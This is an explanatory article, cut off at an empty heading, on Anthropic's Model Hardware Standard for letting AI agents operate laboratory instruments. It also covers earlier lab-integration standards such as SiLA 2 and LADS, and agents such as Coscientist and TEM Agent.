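# Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard for AI control of laboratory equipment

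## What the Model Hardware Standard is and what problem it addresses

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification from the AI company Anthropic that lets AI agents find, understand and operate programmable equipment such as microscopes, lasers, robotic arms and pipetting robots. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, acting, reading the result and deciding on the next step. Anthropic began the project with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia that is part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). Anthropic opened MHS to selected laboratories and manufacturers as a research preview on 27 August 2026.

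The central component of MHS is the driver, software that translates between a computer and one hardware device. According to Anthropic, every MHS driver accepts the same few commands, chiefly "read" to get a value and "write" to set one, and provides a description of the device for the agent to consult. The device must have a programmable interface, meaning any way for software to send it commands.

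Anthropic describes MHS as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with agents running on other companies' models as well as on Anthropic's own model, Claude. One way for an agent to reach the equipment is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI applications to software tools and data. In an interview at the launch with Forlini (2026), published in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, Alek Kemeny of Anthropic's technical staff called MCP "kind of like the USB for AI to software connection". *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes MHS as the hardware counterpart of MCP, a comparison that most coverage settled on.

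### The release of 27 August 2026

Six organisations tried MHS before the launch: the biotechnology company Genentech, the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University, Janelia, the quantum-computer maker QuEra and the laboratory-automation company Tetsuwan Scientific. The announcement included their early projects. Other organisations could apply through a waitlist.

Anthropic also listed equipment makers and software companies, whose commitments varied considerably. Tecan was adding MHS support to its Fluent pipetting robots, and Automata to its laboratory-automation platform. Doosan Robotics and QIAGEN were testing it. Universal Robots had plans, and Danaher was "actively exploring" the possibilities. Even the firmer entries described unfinished work. MBF Bioscience, whose ScanImage program runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories, said its MHS driver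 was still being tested and was not yet available to customers.

For the next phase, Anthropic planned to build safety evaluations with its partners, write what it called a physical safety roadmap against misuse, and extend MHS to more kinds of devices. It was working with manufacturers to build MHS drivers into equipment that has no programmable interface. After that phase, it intended to make the standard open source, along with guidance drawn from the preview, but it gave no date.

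Anthropic did not publish the text of the specification at launch. *Model Hardware Standard*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that a check on 29 August found no official code repository, licence or conformance suite (the tests that would show whether a driver obeys the standard). As elmerdata.ai pointed out in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the word "standard" can mislead, because no standards body had ratified anything. In August, outsiders knew how MHS worked only from Anthropic and the partners it had admitted to the preview.

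### One measurement, three machines

The bicinchoninic acid (BCA) assay, a routine way to measure how much protein a liquid sample contains, shows what MHS is for. A reagent reacts with the protein to form a coloured complex that absorbs light at a wavelength of 562 nanometres, so a sample with more protein lets less of that light through.

To convert absorbance into concentration, the laboratory measures a series of known samples alongside the unknown ones, usually dilutions of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood. One protocol from Opentrons, a maker of laboratory robots, uses seven, each half as concentrated as the one before, from 2,000 down to 31.25 micrograms per millilitre. The laboratory plots the absorbance of these standards against their concentration and uses the resulting curve to find the concentration of each unknown sample. For example, a sample that absorbs more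 than the 250-microgram standard but less than the 500-microgram one has a concentration between the two.

Three machines can do all of this. A liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid, prepares the dilutions, mixes the reagent and adds it to each well of a plate, a plastic tray with rows of small wells, often 96 of them. In the Opentrons protocol, a heated shaker then shakes the plate for 30 seconds and holds it for 30 minutes while the colour develops. A robotic arm carries the plate to a plate reader, which measures the light each well absorbs or emits and returns a table of numbers.

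Each step of the assay is simple enough for any trained technician to do by hand. Genentech chose the assay as its proof of concept for MHS because it requires the instruments to be coordinated. The arm must not reach for the plate while the liquid handler is still pipetting, and the reader's tray must be open when the arm arrives.

The machines often come from different companies. Biosero's *Automating protein characterization* lists an arm from Brooks, a liquid handler from Tecan and a plate reader from BMG Labtech. A laboratory can instead buy everything from one maker. Opentrons, for example, sells a robot with an integrated plate reader and has automated the same assay on it. But the laboratory then depends on that maker for anything it wants to add. Jonah Cool, who heads Anthropic's science partnerships, told Forlini that the company wanted "to avoid vendor lock-in for scientists".

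### Why the machines do not work together

Each of the three comes with its maker's own control program and sometimes an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can use. Researchers have to learn each API separately, and the APIs may be incompatible. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) gives the example of one machine that supports only Python code and another that uses Java.

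Real laboratories can be worse off than that. At Carnegie Mellon, according to noze, the same three kinds of machine were controlled from three computers that had nothing in common. The arm had no API, but a scheduling program monitored a folder and ran any job files that appeared in it. The liquid handler took commands only through ActiveX/COM, an old Windows technology that lets one program control another. The plate reader's software could be operated only through on-screen buttons.

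Suppose a researcher there wants the arm to fetch a plate as soon as the pipetting ends. Somebody must write a program that detects the end of the run through the Windows technology, writes a job file in the scheduler's format and puts it in the right folder. A second program then has to start the reader by working the on-screen controls as a person would. The Carnegie Mellon team connected its reader this way, so the term "programmable interface" includes on-screen controls that software can operate, even if the manufacturer never meant software to operate them.

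Scientists mostly write such programs themselves, for one experiment or one laboratory, as MBF Bioscience notes of microscopy. One microscope set-up at Janelia needed seven vendor programs with no shared interface. Anthropic says that integrating a laboratory's or factory's hardware usually takes weeks, if not months, and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes, but it published no controlled comparison to support these figures. Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, also describes "weeks of work" for complicated experiments, but Bast helped create MHS and so is not a neutral source.

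Besides the problems with code, running lab equipment takes physical knowledge that the code doesn't contain. A robotic arm's list of commands, for example, does not include the arm's weight, which affects how fast it can safely swing. Anthropic says such facts are kept in paper manuals, on somebody's computer or in the unwritten habits of experienced staff. In the protein assay, solutions foam if a robot handles them roughly, and the foam interferes with both the pipetting and the optical reading. An experienced technician sees bubbles and slows down, but the machine's software reports an error, and researchers at Genentech had to explain to Claude that the cause was physical and not a bug.

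Cool described the effect of such gaps in TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*: "In many cases, the science doesn't happen because you can't use the equipment." MHS drivers therefore include space for plain-language notes, where a user can record information from the manual or the technician.

### Counting the links

The engineering case for a shared interface is that devices no longer need custom links to one another. Bast told Buntz that, before MHS, a camera and a microscope stage needed a custom link between them, and every further device made the setup more complicated. With MHS, Bast said, "each device connects once through one interface".

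If any device in a laboratory may need to exchange data or commands with any other, each pair of devices may need its own translator. A laboratory with n devices has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with six devices needs up to 15 translators, assuming each translator works in both directions. With a shared interface, the same laboratory needs six drivers, one per device.

| Devices | Translators, if every pair needs one | Drivers for a shared interface |
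|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

With three devices, as in the protein assay, the two columns are equal, so a shared interface saves no links. It becomes an advantage as a laboratory adds devices. With a shared interface, a seventh device needs one more driver, while without it the laboratory may have to write six more translators.

Six machines need at most fifteen pairwise links, and most experiments need fewer because some pairs of devices have nothing to exchange. A laboratory can also avoid pairwise links without MHS by writing one central program that commands every machine through its own API. For six machines, that takes six links, the same number as MHS.

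Any work MHS saves compared with that laboratory would have to come from reusing drivers. A custom link normally serves only the people who wrote it, while a driver for a common standard can serve every laboratory that owns the same model of machine. Ten laboratories with the same six machines could therefore share six drivers instead of writing sixty links. This is an inference from how standards generally work, and Anthropic has not measured it. The saving also depends on manufacturers or users publishing good drivers, and on drivers from different developers behaving alike, which is hard to ensure without a suite of conformance tests.

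### What the count omits

Translators are the easiest part of integration to count, but connecting an instrument also differs from connecting software. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol between agents and instruments, explains the difference by describing an instrument as a "stateful, physically embodied resource". A program can look up the same database entry twice without changing anything, but a liquid handler that receives the same "dispense" command twice spoils the well.

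Timing is the clearest example. The colour in a protein assay develops over a set period, and if the arm is busy with another plate when the 30 minutes are up, the incubation runs too long. Common commands make it easier for a program to detect the clash, but a person or an agent still has to plan the schedule. Other experiments leave far less room for timing errors. MBF Bioscience describes having to align images from two-photon microscopy, a laser technique for imaging living tissue, with an animal's behaviour and the delivery of each stimulus.

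To move a plate, an arm also needs data on the plate's height, where to grip it and which way round it sits. If the plate goes into the reader back to front, the reader will measure every well correctly but the results will be assigned to the wrong samples, even if the software has no fault. NIST, the US standards institute, treats the exchange of sample holders between instruments as a subject for a separate standard, because holders differ in form, size and capacity, and an instrument may accept only some of them.

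Calibration is another problem, and the known samples in the protein assay correct for only some errors. If the plate reader measures 5 percent too high in every well, the curve shifts along with the unknowns and the result barely changes. But if the liquid handler delivers 5 percent too little of a thick sample while dispensing the thinner standards correctly, the result comes out about 5 percent low, even though every device reports success.

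*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, accepts that a common driver can reduce integration work and make safety information visible, but says the driver cannot determine accurate limits itself or guarantee that a user's notes are complete. It lists further requirements, including units, calibration data, and the age and uncertainty of each sensor reading. The specification was unpublished at launch, so outside engineers could not check which of these an MHS driver must supply.

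## Earlier ways of connecting laboratory instruments, up to mid-2026

Laboratories automated chains of instruments long before an AI model could operate any of them. Some bought scheduling software, many wrote their own scripts, and two open standards were designed to make the connections reusable. The first AI agents in laboratories mostly relied on this earlier work.

### Schedulers and scripts

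A laboratory that processes many samples often places its instruments around a robotic arm and runs them with a scheduler, a program that contains a driver for each machine and works out where each plate goes and when. The liquid handler can then start on a second plate while the first is incubating. IntuitionLabs' *Lab Automation Companies Compared* (2026) lists Momentum and Cellario among the commercial schedulers.

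Schedulers work best when the procedure rarely changes. *Towards robotic laboratory automation plug & play* (Wolf, Zsoldos and colleagues, 2024) compares hard-programmed robotic cells to the special-purpose machinery in car factories. Both are fast and repeatable, but research laboratories keep changing their procedures.

Research groups therefore tend to write their own code, mostly in Python, according to *IvoryOS*, a paper on software for self-driving laboratories. In these automated laboratories, an algorithm chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones. One of the best known, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made 36 of 57 target inorganic compounds in 17 days without human intervention. *LAP* reports that the A-Lab's control software managed 28 devices of 16 types through hand-written adapters, which used five communication methods.

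Some instruments have no suitable interface to write an adapter for. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* describes a lab whose builders chose synthesis equipment partly for its programming interfaces. They could not find an instrument for measuring particle size and surface charge that was both precise enough and fully controllable by software, so they wrote a program that imitated key presses and mouse clicks in the software supplied by the instrument's manufacturer. They called this method "not very robust" because an unexpected notification can disrupt the sequence.

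Chemists at Liverpool partly avoided the software problem by using a mobile robot in place of a researcher. The robot moved around an ordinary laboratory, used unmodified equipment and ran about 700 experiments in eight days. NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* attributes the general difficulty to a century of designing instruments for human operators, and calls attempts to adapt them for AI "fragile hacks rather than robust interfaces".

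### How SiLA 2 works

Standardization in Lab Automation (SiLA), a non-profit consortium of software suppliers, system integrators and pharmaceutical companies, was founded in 2008. Its first standard defined about 100 commands for some 30 classes of device. The consortium later replaced it with SiLA 2, an open standard for communication between laboratory instruments and software, and released version 1.0 in 2019.

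In SiLA 2, each instrument has a server, a program that represents it on the network. The server can run inside the instrument or on a computer beside it. The software that controls the instrument is the client. UniteLabs' *SiLA* explains that the two exchange compact binary messages through gRPC, a widely used system that lets a program on one computer call functions on another.

Suppose the heated shaker in the protein assay has a SiLA 2 server. The laboratory's control program first finds it by broadcasting a message on the local network and receiving a list of available servers. Computers find printers in a similar way, and one company's SiLA software installs Apple's Bonjour Print Services to find servers. If the shaker is on another network, a user can enter its address by hand. Since version 1.1, released in 2022, a server can also open a connection to a cloud platform.

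The control program then requests the shaker's features, which are groups of related functions. *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* gives the example of a magnetic stirrer with one feature for heating, one for stirring and a mandatory standard feature that documents the others. The shaker could be organised the same way.

Each feature contains properties, which the client can read, and commands, which make the instrument do something. CETONI's manual for its SiLA software, *SiLA 2 Add-on*, explains that both can be "observable" or "unobservable". The shaker's current temperature would be an observable property, so the client could subscribe to it and receive every change. The shaker's serial number would be unobservable because it never changes. Shaking for 30 seconds would be an observable command, which reports its progress while it runs.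 Changing a setting would be an unobservable command because it takes almost no time.

The developer describes all this in an XML file, a structured text file that software can read. The tutorial *SiLA 2 hands on* (2019) includes one for an automated freezer. The file defines a single command, which stores a rack of tubes and takes one parameter, the rack's barcode, which must be text. SiLA's tools use this file to generate the code for exchanging messages, but they cannot generate the code that moves the rack. The developer has to write that code, and the tutorial marks the place for it with a "TODO" comment.

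#### Errors

SiLA 2 reports different kinds of failure in different ways, as UniteLabs' *Error handling in connectors* explains for developers. If the shaker's feature allows temperatures up to 70°C and the control program requests 90°C, the server returns a validation error naming the faulty parameter, and the heating never starts. Each declared range covers a single parameter and stays fixed while the server is running. If the permitted temperature depends on another value in the same command, the developer has to write a separate check.

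A framework error means the client has broken the protocol's rules. For example, a client might repeat a command while the first run is still going, even though the developer allows only one run at a time. Communication errors cover lost connections and corrupted messages.

Execution errors happen while the instrument is working. A developer who anticipates a blocked door can declare this error in the feature, with its own identifier and a description. A programmer can then write a response in advance, such as pausing the run and asking somebody to clear the door. If the developer has not declared the error, the client receives only a message the developer wrote. UniteLabs recommends that this message include the instrument's own error code and a suggestion for what to try next.

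#### What compliance does not guarantee

Because servers describe themselves, a client can operate an instrument that its programmers have never seen. CETONI's software uses these descriptions to generate a control panel for any SiLA 2 device. In its automated scripts, however, a user can replace one pump with another only if the new pump's server has exactly the same features. Pumps from two manufacturers can therefore both follow SiLA 2 and still not be interchangeable in a script.

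*LAP*, a paper promoting its developers' own protocol, argues that SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits or reserve an instrument for one user. Both criticisms seem too strong, since a SiLA 2 feature can declare a parameter's permitted range, and the 2019 tutorial lists instrument locking among SiLA 2's functions. *LAP* more convincingly points out that SiLA 2 does not grade commands by hazard or require measurements to include their uncertainty. It also says that SiLA 2 was built for conventional software already programmed to send particular commands.

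### OPC UA, LADS and open libraries

The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) extends OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machinery, to laboratory equipment. SiLA 2 organises an instrument by its features, whereas LADS describes it through two views, according to the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*. The hardware view covers the device and its components, including installation dates and calibration, and the functional view covers what the device can do.

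LADS also specifies how an instrument should return its results. The OPC Foundation's *Automation* lists user information, timestamps and sample identifiers among the data that accompany the results. But the identifiers indicate which sample the software expected in each well, so they would not show that a plate had been put into the reader back to front.

PyLabRobot is an open-source Python library, presented in the journal *Device* in 2023, that provides one interface for liquid-handling robots from different manufacturers. A scientist writes general commands to draw up and dispense liquid, and a separate module for each robot translates them. This requires nothing of manufacturers, but somebody has to write and maintain the modules.

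Shared software of this kind already works well at synchrotrons, large facilities that produce intense X-rays. *LAP* reports that 26 of the 28 experimental stations at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron use two Python tools, Bluesky and Ophyd. Ophyd represents each device as a Python object with a uniform structure, and Bluesky runs the experiments. Beneath them, a control system called EPICS makes readings and settings available over the network as named variables. But a synchrotron can choose one system for the whole facility, whereas laboratory instrument makers sell to thousands of separate customers.

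### Why many instruments still lack support

Nobody seems to have published a count of the instruments that support each standard. SLAS, the professional society for laboratory automation, publishes ratings from 1 to 5 and invites users to add their own. These ratings are better read as informed opinion than as market data.

| Standard | Adoption | Maturity | Vendor support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical dimensions of microplates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
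| Web-style programming interfaces (REST) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| SiLA | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| OPC UA LADS | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PyLabRobot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The microplate standard fixes a plate's outer size at 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres and the positions of its wells, so a plate from one company fits a reader from another. It received top marks in all three columns, while no standard for controlling instruments came close on vendor support. SiLA scored 3 for vendor support, which on SLAS's scale means that major manufacturers have adopted it. A 5 would mean that all manufacturers have.

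A survey of manufacturers at a 2024 trade fair also found growing support for SiLA 2, with LADS less established. Berger conducted it for a master's thesis with Roche, *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, and then used SiLA 2 to connect a balance, a pH meter and a robotic arm to prepare buffer solutions. This worked, but Berger had to write the servers. LADS had no reference implementation in Python, so Berger compared SiLA 2 with a basic OPC UA server instead.

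Researchers were already used to writing servers. According to *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab*, very few devices came with a SiLA 2 server in 2021, so the researchers needed translators between SiLA 2 and each manufacturer's protocol. In *Control of parallelized bioreactors I*, researchers wrote one for a system of 48 small bioreactors that communicated over RS-232, a type of serial connection dating from the 1960s. Some manufacturers have since added support themselves, including INTEGRA, which added SiLA 2 commands to its WELLJET reagent dispenser.

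Age is only part of the explanation. *Accelerating Discovery in Natural Science Laboratories with AI and Robotics* (2025), which summarises a 2024 workshop on laboratory robotics, notes that long-established companies have older products and proprietary interfaces to support, while smaller firms can start from scratch. The integrators and standards bodies that Berger interviewed thought user demand strongly influences whether manufacturers adopt a standard. Supporting a standard also takes continuing work. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* describes SiLA 2 as mature but warns that many instruments lack good machine-readable descriptions and that differences between software versions build up over time.

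A laboratory that uses SiLA 2 still has integration work to do. A research campaign across Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka used ChemOS 2.0, which controls devices through SiLA 2. The campaign made and tested more than 1,000 candidate materials for organic lasers and identified 21 top performers. However, *LAP* notes that the team had to build custom links between the sites, which would not carry over to another laboratory.

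By July 2026, some large customers were trying to change manufacturers' incentives. UniteLabs' *End Times Are Nigh for the 'Fragmentation Tax'* (2026) reports that automation leads at Roche, Bayer, Takeda, BioNTech, Lonza, Novo Nordisk and the Botnar Institute signed a letter of intent to require open connections on new equipment. UniteLabs sells software built on SiLA 2 and stands to benefit from such a requirement. Even if the signatories follow through, the requirement won't cover older instruments, many of which laboratories will keep for years.

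### Language models reach the instruments

In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues presented Coscientist, an early demonstration that a language model could plan a chemistry experiment and have machines carry it out. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to run palladium-catalysed cross-coupling reactions, a common way of joining two carbon-based molecules. The system searched the web for chemical information, looked up the equipment's documentation, wrote code for its programming interface and sent the commands.

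This let Coscientist use equipment without a driver built for the model, but only if the equipment had a programming interface and good documentation. For each new instrument, the model had to work out the commands from a manual written for people. ChemCrow, another GPT-4 system from the same period, instead used 18 chemistry tools that its developers had to integrate separately.

Later systems could present such tools to a model through MCP. One of the best documented is TEM Agent, from Berkeley Lab's Molecular Foundry, in which Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a transmission electron microscope. This type of microscope passes a beam of electrons through a very thin sample to show detail down to individual atoms.

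#### TEM Agent

TEM Agent has four MCP servers, one each for the microscope, a high-speed detector and two databases of past experiments. A user types a request into the coding tool Claude Code on a laptop, and Claude chooses from a set of predefined tools. It can, for example, read the position of the sample stage or change the focus, but it cannot write its own code to control the microscope. Wall and colleagues designed each tool so that using it wrongly would not damage the instrument.

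The team also gave Claude a short text about this microscope because Claude interpreted words such as "tilt" and "rotation" inconsistently. The text defined these terms, outlined a typical experiment and recorded calibration facts, such as the camera length that corresponds to a given setting.

In one test, a researcher asked Claude to adjust the focus until the image had the highest standard deviation, a measure of how much its brightness varies. Claude changed the focus in 20-nanometre steps, took an image after each one, and moved back one step when the standard deviation fell. The highest value was about 1,811, and the final image scored about 1,806. Nobody had programmed this routine beforehand. The search is simple, however, and if a sample produced several peaks in standard deviation, it could stop at a small one before reaching the best focus.

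A second test involved tomography, which combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional reconstruction. Claude tilted the sample from 0 to 20 degrees in 5-degree steps, refocusing and taking an image at each of the five angles. This was a short demonstration of the procedure, since the team's own instructions to Claude describe steps of 1 or 2 degrees. A person had set the height of the stage beforehand, and an existing program handled the focusing.

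The third test required more expertise. Some electron-microscopy methods reconstruct a detailed image from many overlapping measurements, and the operator has to choose how far to move the beam between them. Claude found settings from successful past experiments and used the right tool for the calculation, an ordinary program the team had written. The detector settings allowed a reconstruction area about 46 ångströms wide (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The tool is designed to use a beam about a third as wide, or roughly 15 ångströms. For neighbouring measurements to overlap by 85 percent, the beam can move only 15 percent of its width each time, or about 2.3 ångströms. The tool selected 2.2, and the data produced a high-quality image of a gold nanoparticle.

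The Molecular Foundry describes the tomography as having "minimal human supervision or errors", but the paper gives no success rate for any of the tests. It reports that Claude chose different sequences of actions when a request was repeated. The researchers stopped sending full microscope images to Claude because the images were expensive to process and Claude interpreted them poorly. They expected dedicated software to outperform an agent at any single task in the near term, but thought an agent would have an advantage in a shared facility, where visitors bring different samples and experiments every day.

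#### Other agents in 2025 and 2026

Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EAA*, gave images a larger role. Their system runs microscopy experiments using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. A laboratory can let the agent direct the whole procedure or write a fixed routine that consults the model only at certain points. The fixed routine avoids some of the unpredictability that Wall and colleagues encountered, because ordinary code decides the order of the steps. The researchers demonstrated the system at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron in Illinois.

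*Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026) presents an agent that operates instruments through their on-screen software. Its developers chose this approach because most programs for measuring and analysing materials are closed and designed for human users. The approach resembles the earlier use of simulated mouse clicks, except that a model can look at the screen before deciding where to click. That should help with unexpected pop-ups, but the agent still depends on the layout of each manufacturer's software.

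### The work that remained

TEM Agent shows how much custom software can be needed to control an instrument through conversation. Before adding Claude, the Berkeley team had written Python code to control the microscope through its manufacturer's Windows interface. The detector needed separate code, which ran scripts inside another company's software. Both control computers were cut off from the internet, so the team installed a custom server program on each to relay commands over the local network. Taking a single image required about 35 lines of code to check the settings, prepare the detector and transfer the data.

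Wall and colleagues found the MCP layer fairly easy to add once all this was in place, but described the code underneath as "challenging and time consuming" to write. They expected the same approach to work quickly on other instruments that already have programming interfaces, such as some atomic force microscopes. For equipment without one, they would still have had to write the underlying code, which was the hardest part, even with MCP.

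Coscientist needed less preparation for each machine only because its equipment already had a documented programming interface. *EAA* can exchange tools with other MCP applications, but someone still has to write the code that moves a particular microscope. *UniLabOS* (2025), which proposes an operating system for AI-run laboratories, notes that each new device often needs its own driver and "fragile glue code" to connect it to everything else.

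Language models could help write some of that code. In the Roche project, Berger used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn instrument manuals into SiLA 2 feature definitions. The results were promising, but a person still had to check the output, and the manuals needed to be better. In July 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a research roadmap for the field, placed standards such as SiLA 2 beneath the agents and again called for hardware interfaces that do not depend on the manufacturer.

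## How Anthropic came to laboratory hardware, 2025 to mid-2026

Anthropic launched its first product for scientists, Claude for Life Sciences, in October 2025. It connected Claude to databases and other software but could not operate laboratory equipment, so people still ran the experiments. By then Anthropic had tried Claude on a robot but had not yet published the results. Less than a year after the launch, the company released MHS, which grew out of an idea from Janelia's microscopes.

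### Claude for Life Sciences

The product worked mainly through connectors, which gave Claude access to platforms that scientists already used. According to Anthropic, Claude could answer questions using a laboratory's records in Benchling, an electronic notebook service, and link to the experiments behind each answer. Other connectors let it search biomedical papers on PubMed or analyse single-cell data through 10x Genomics. Scientists could also write "skills", folders of instructions and scripts for a particular procedure. Anthropic's first scientific skill checked the quality of single-cell RNA data.

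With these tools, Claude could draft a protocol before an experiment and analyse the data afterwards. Anthropic cited results from Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory protocols, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, against 0.74 for the earlier Sonnet 4 and 0.79 for humans. But questions about a written protocol don't cover problems at the bench, such as the foaming at Genentech that Claude later mistook for a software bug.

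At the launch, Anthropic called faster scientific progress a core part of its mission and said it wanted AI models eventually to make discoveries "autonomously". A model might do that using only a computer in mathematics or when working with existing data, but in experimental biology it would also need a way to run experiments.

### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic took eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to a warehouse to program robot dogs. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the company divided them at random into two teams and asked both to make a robot fetch beach balls. One team could use Claude, while the other "had to rely only on the internet and their own ingenuity", according to Ilie, Freeman and Troy's account for Anthropic. The robot was a Go2, which costs $16,900 according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*.

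The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six, according to Anthropic's captions, which MarketNews' *Project Fetch* (2026) reposted. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. It did especially well at connecting to the robot and at detection, while the other team did better at some tasks that involved steering the robot by hand. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code. It was the only one to make substantial progress towards the final goal of having the robot retrieve a ball with no human control.

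With only two teams, Anthropic could not separate the effect of Claude's help from differences between the people. One team may have had better programmers, and random assignment evens out such differences only when there are many teams. The experiment also measured how much Claude helped people, not how well it could control a robot by itself. Before the trial, Ilie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model they were using, could not do the tasks alone. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot.

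By June 2026, Anthropic had run a second phase, giving the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Benzinga reports that the model matched or exceeded both of the original teams on the tasks tested, with far less code than the team that had used Claude. It could move the robot into position to push the ball, but it still could not fetch the ball because it could not control the motion precisely enough to guide it back to the start. Anthropic warned that language models were far from having solved robotics.

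The difficulty of connecting to the robot resembles the reason Anthropic later gave for creating MHS. In a promotional video quoted by Buntz, Kemeny said that the company had spent the past year putting AI to work in laboratories and factories and "kept hitting the same wall", because there was no common way to connect a model to physical equipment. Kemeny was not talking about the robot dogs, so any direct link between Project Fetch and MHS is an inference. The dates are consistent with a link, since the first trial took place in August 2025, a year before the video.

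### The partnership with HHMI and the Allen Institute

On 2 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with HHMI and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. Cool told Fortune (2026) that the two were ideal partners because of their existing role in modern science. Researchers in many fields, for example, use the Allen Institute's maps of where individual genes are active in the mouse brain. HHMI's Janelia campus had spent two decades developing research tools, including proteins that reveal changes in calcium inside living cells and electron microscopes for studying the brain's structure.

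Under its agreement with the Allen Institute, Anthropic planned systems in which several agents would divide the analysis of biological data, hoping to cut months of manual work to hours. Under the Janelia agreement, the plan was to develop specialised agents for laboratories and integrate them with instruments. The announcement did not mention a hardware standard, but those agents would need some way to connect to the instruments.

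Anthropic also expected to learn from its partners, saying that daily use at the Allen Institute would reveal failures that do not appear in more controlled settings. Janelia could presumably provide similar feedback about equipment, although Anthropic did not say so at the time.

The announcement was more cautious about autonomy than the October launch had been. Anthropic described Claude as a tool that would add to human scientific judgement without replacing it, and promised that researchers would stay in control of the direction of their work. The two positions are compatible if people choose the questions and agents carry out the experiments, roughly the division of labour Bast later described to Buntz. Bast said MHS let a scientist concentrate on "actual scientific questions", and that once everything was connected, "running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it".

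### The shared dictionary at Janelia

Bast works in Janelia's Spruston lab. According to noze, MHS started with Bast's idea of keeping every device's state in a single dictionary that all the laboratory's programs could read. noze gives no date for the idea, so it is unclear whether Bast had it before Anthropic became involved.

The best-described example is a two-photon microscope used by Virginie Ruetten, a scientist in Janelia's Ahrens lab who studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. This kind of microscope focuses a laser on a tiny spot inside living tissue. Fluorescent molecules light up only where the beam is intense enough for them to absorb two photons almost at once, which lets the microscope image a thin layer below the surface. It builds the image by moving the spot across the tissue, so the software has to match each detector signal to the beam's position.

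Ruetten's set-up had seven vendor programs, which somebody had to start in a fixed order. The detectors ran in MATLAB, a programming environment common in engineering and neuroscience, while the cameras ran in separate software. noze does not explain why the order mattered. A common reason in such systems is that one program has to connect to another, and fails if the other is not running yet.

#### How a shared state dictionary works

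In programming, a dictionary is a collection of named values. A program can look up "stage depth" and find "150 micrometres" without knowing which motor moves the stage or which company made it. Bast's dictionary sat in shared memory, a part of a computer's working memory that several programs can use at once. noze reports that any program that attached to this memory could read the whole dictionary.

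Neither Janelia nor Anthropic had published the dictionary's format when MHS launched, but a simple version for a microscope might contain entries like these:

| Entry | Value | Program that writes it | Programs that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target depth | 180 micrometres | Experiment control | Stage |
| Actual depth | 150 micrometres | Stage | Experiment control, image recording |
| Recording | On | Experiment control | Detector, camera |
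| Latest camera frame | 4,212 | Camera | Image recording |

To move the stage, the experiment program changes the target depth from 150 to 180. The stage's own program detects the change, starts the motor and updates the actual depth as the stage moves. The experiment program waits until the two values match before it begins recording. It never has to contact the stage's program directly. The programs can start in almost any order, because one that starts late can read the current values from the dictionary.

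An agent can also read these entries to find out what the whole microscope is doing, and write new values to them to change a setting. Reading and writing are also the two main commands of the finished MHS driver. Bast used MHS to make a microscope move across a sample of neurons, change depth and capture side views in real time.

Shared memory is also fast, because programs on the same computer can exchange data without sending messages over a network. Bast told Buntz that devices connected through MHS communicate "at bare-metal speed". The speed matters for a microscope that records many images per second. A language model often needs several seconds to decide on its next step, so the agent can choose the settings and leave the rapid exchanges to ordinary programs.

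The basic idea is older than MHS. EPICS, the control system used at synchrotrons, has worked in a similar way for decades. Anthropic's additions, such as the plain-language information about each device, were mainly for the agent.

#### Why a new camera took minutes

Before the change, adding a camera to Ruetten's microscope took several days. Afterwards it took minutes, according to Ruetten's account as noze reports it. Ruetten also said that the effort of integration stopped growing with the number of devices.

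The dictionary is part of the reason, because the camera no longer needs its own link to each of the other programs. Custom links can require changing software that already works, then testing that nothing has broken. With the dictionary, the camera's program reads the "recording" entry and writes its own frame numbers, and the existing programs don't have to change until one of them needs the new data. Each new device still takes work, but about the same amount each time.

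The dictionary alone probably does not explain the drop from days to minutes, because someone still has to supply the code that translates between the camera and the dictionary, and writing it by hand could easily take longer than a few minutes. Either Ruetten's camera already had suitable code or, more likely, Claude wrote some of it, since Bast said the agent speeds up setup. The comparison therefore mixes the benefits of a shared dictionary and an AI that writes code. It also rests on one scientist's experience with one microscope.

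A shared dictionary creates problems of its own. If two programs write different target depths, the stage may follow whichever came last. If the stage's program crashes, the last depth it wrote stays in the dictionary and looks like a current reading unless each entry has a timestamp. Ordinary shared memory also works only within one computer, while many laboratories spread their instruments over several. Anthropic says that MHS devices can also communicate across networks, so the standard must contain more than Bast's original idea. However, outsiders could not check how it handled conflicting commands or old readings.

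### The science programme of mid-2026

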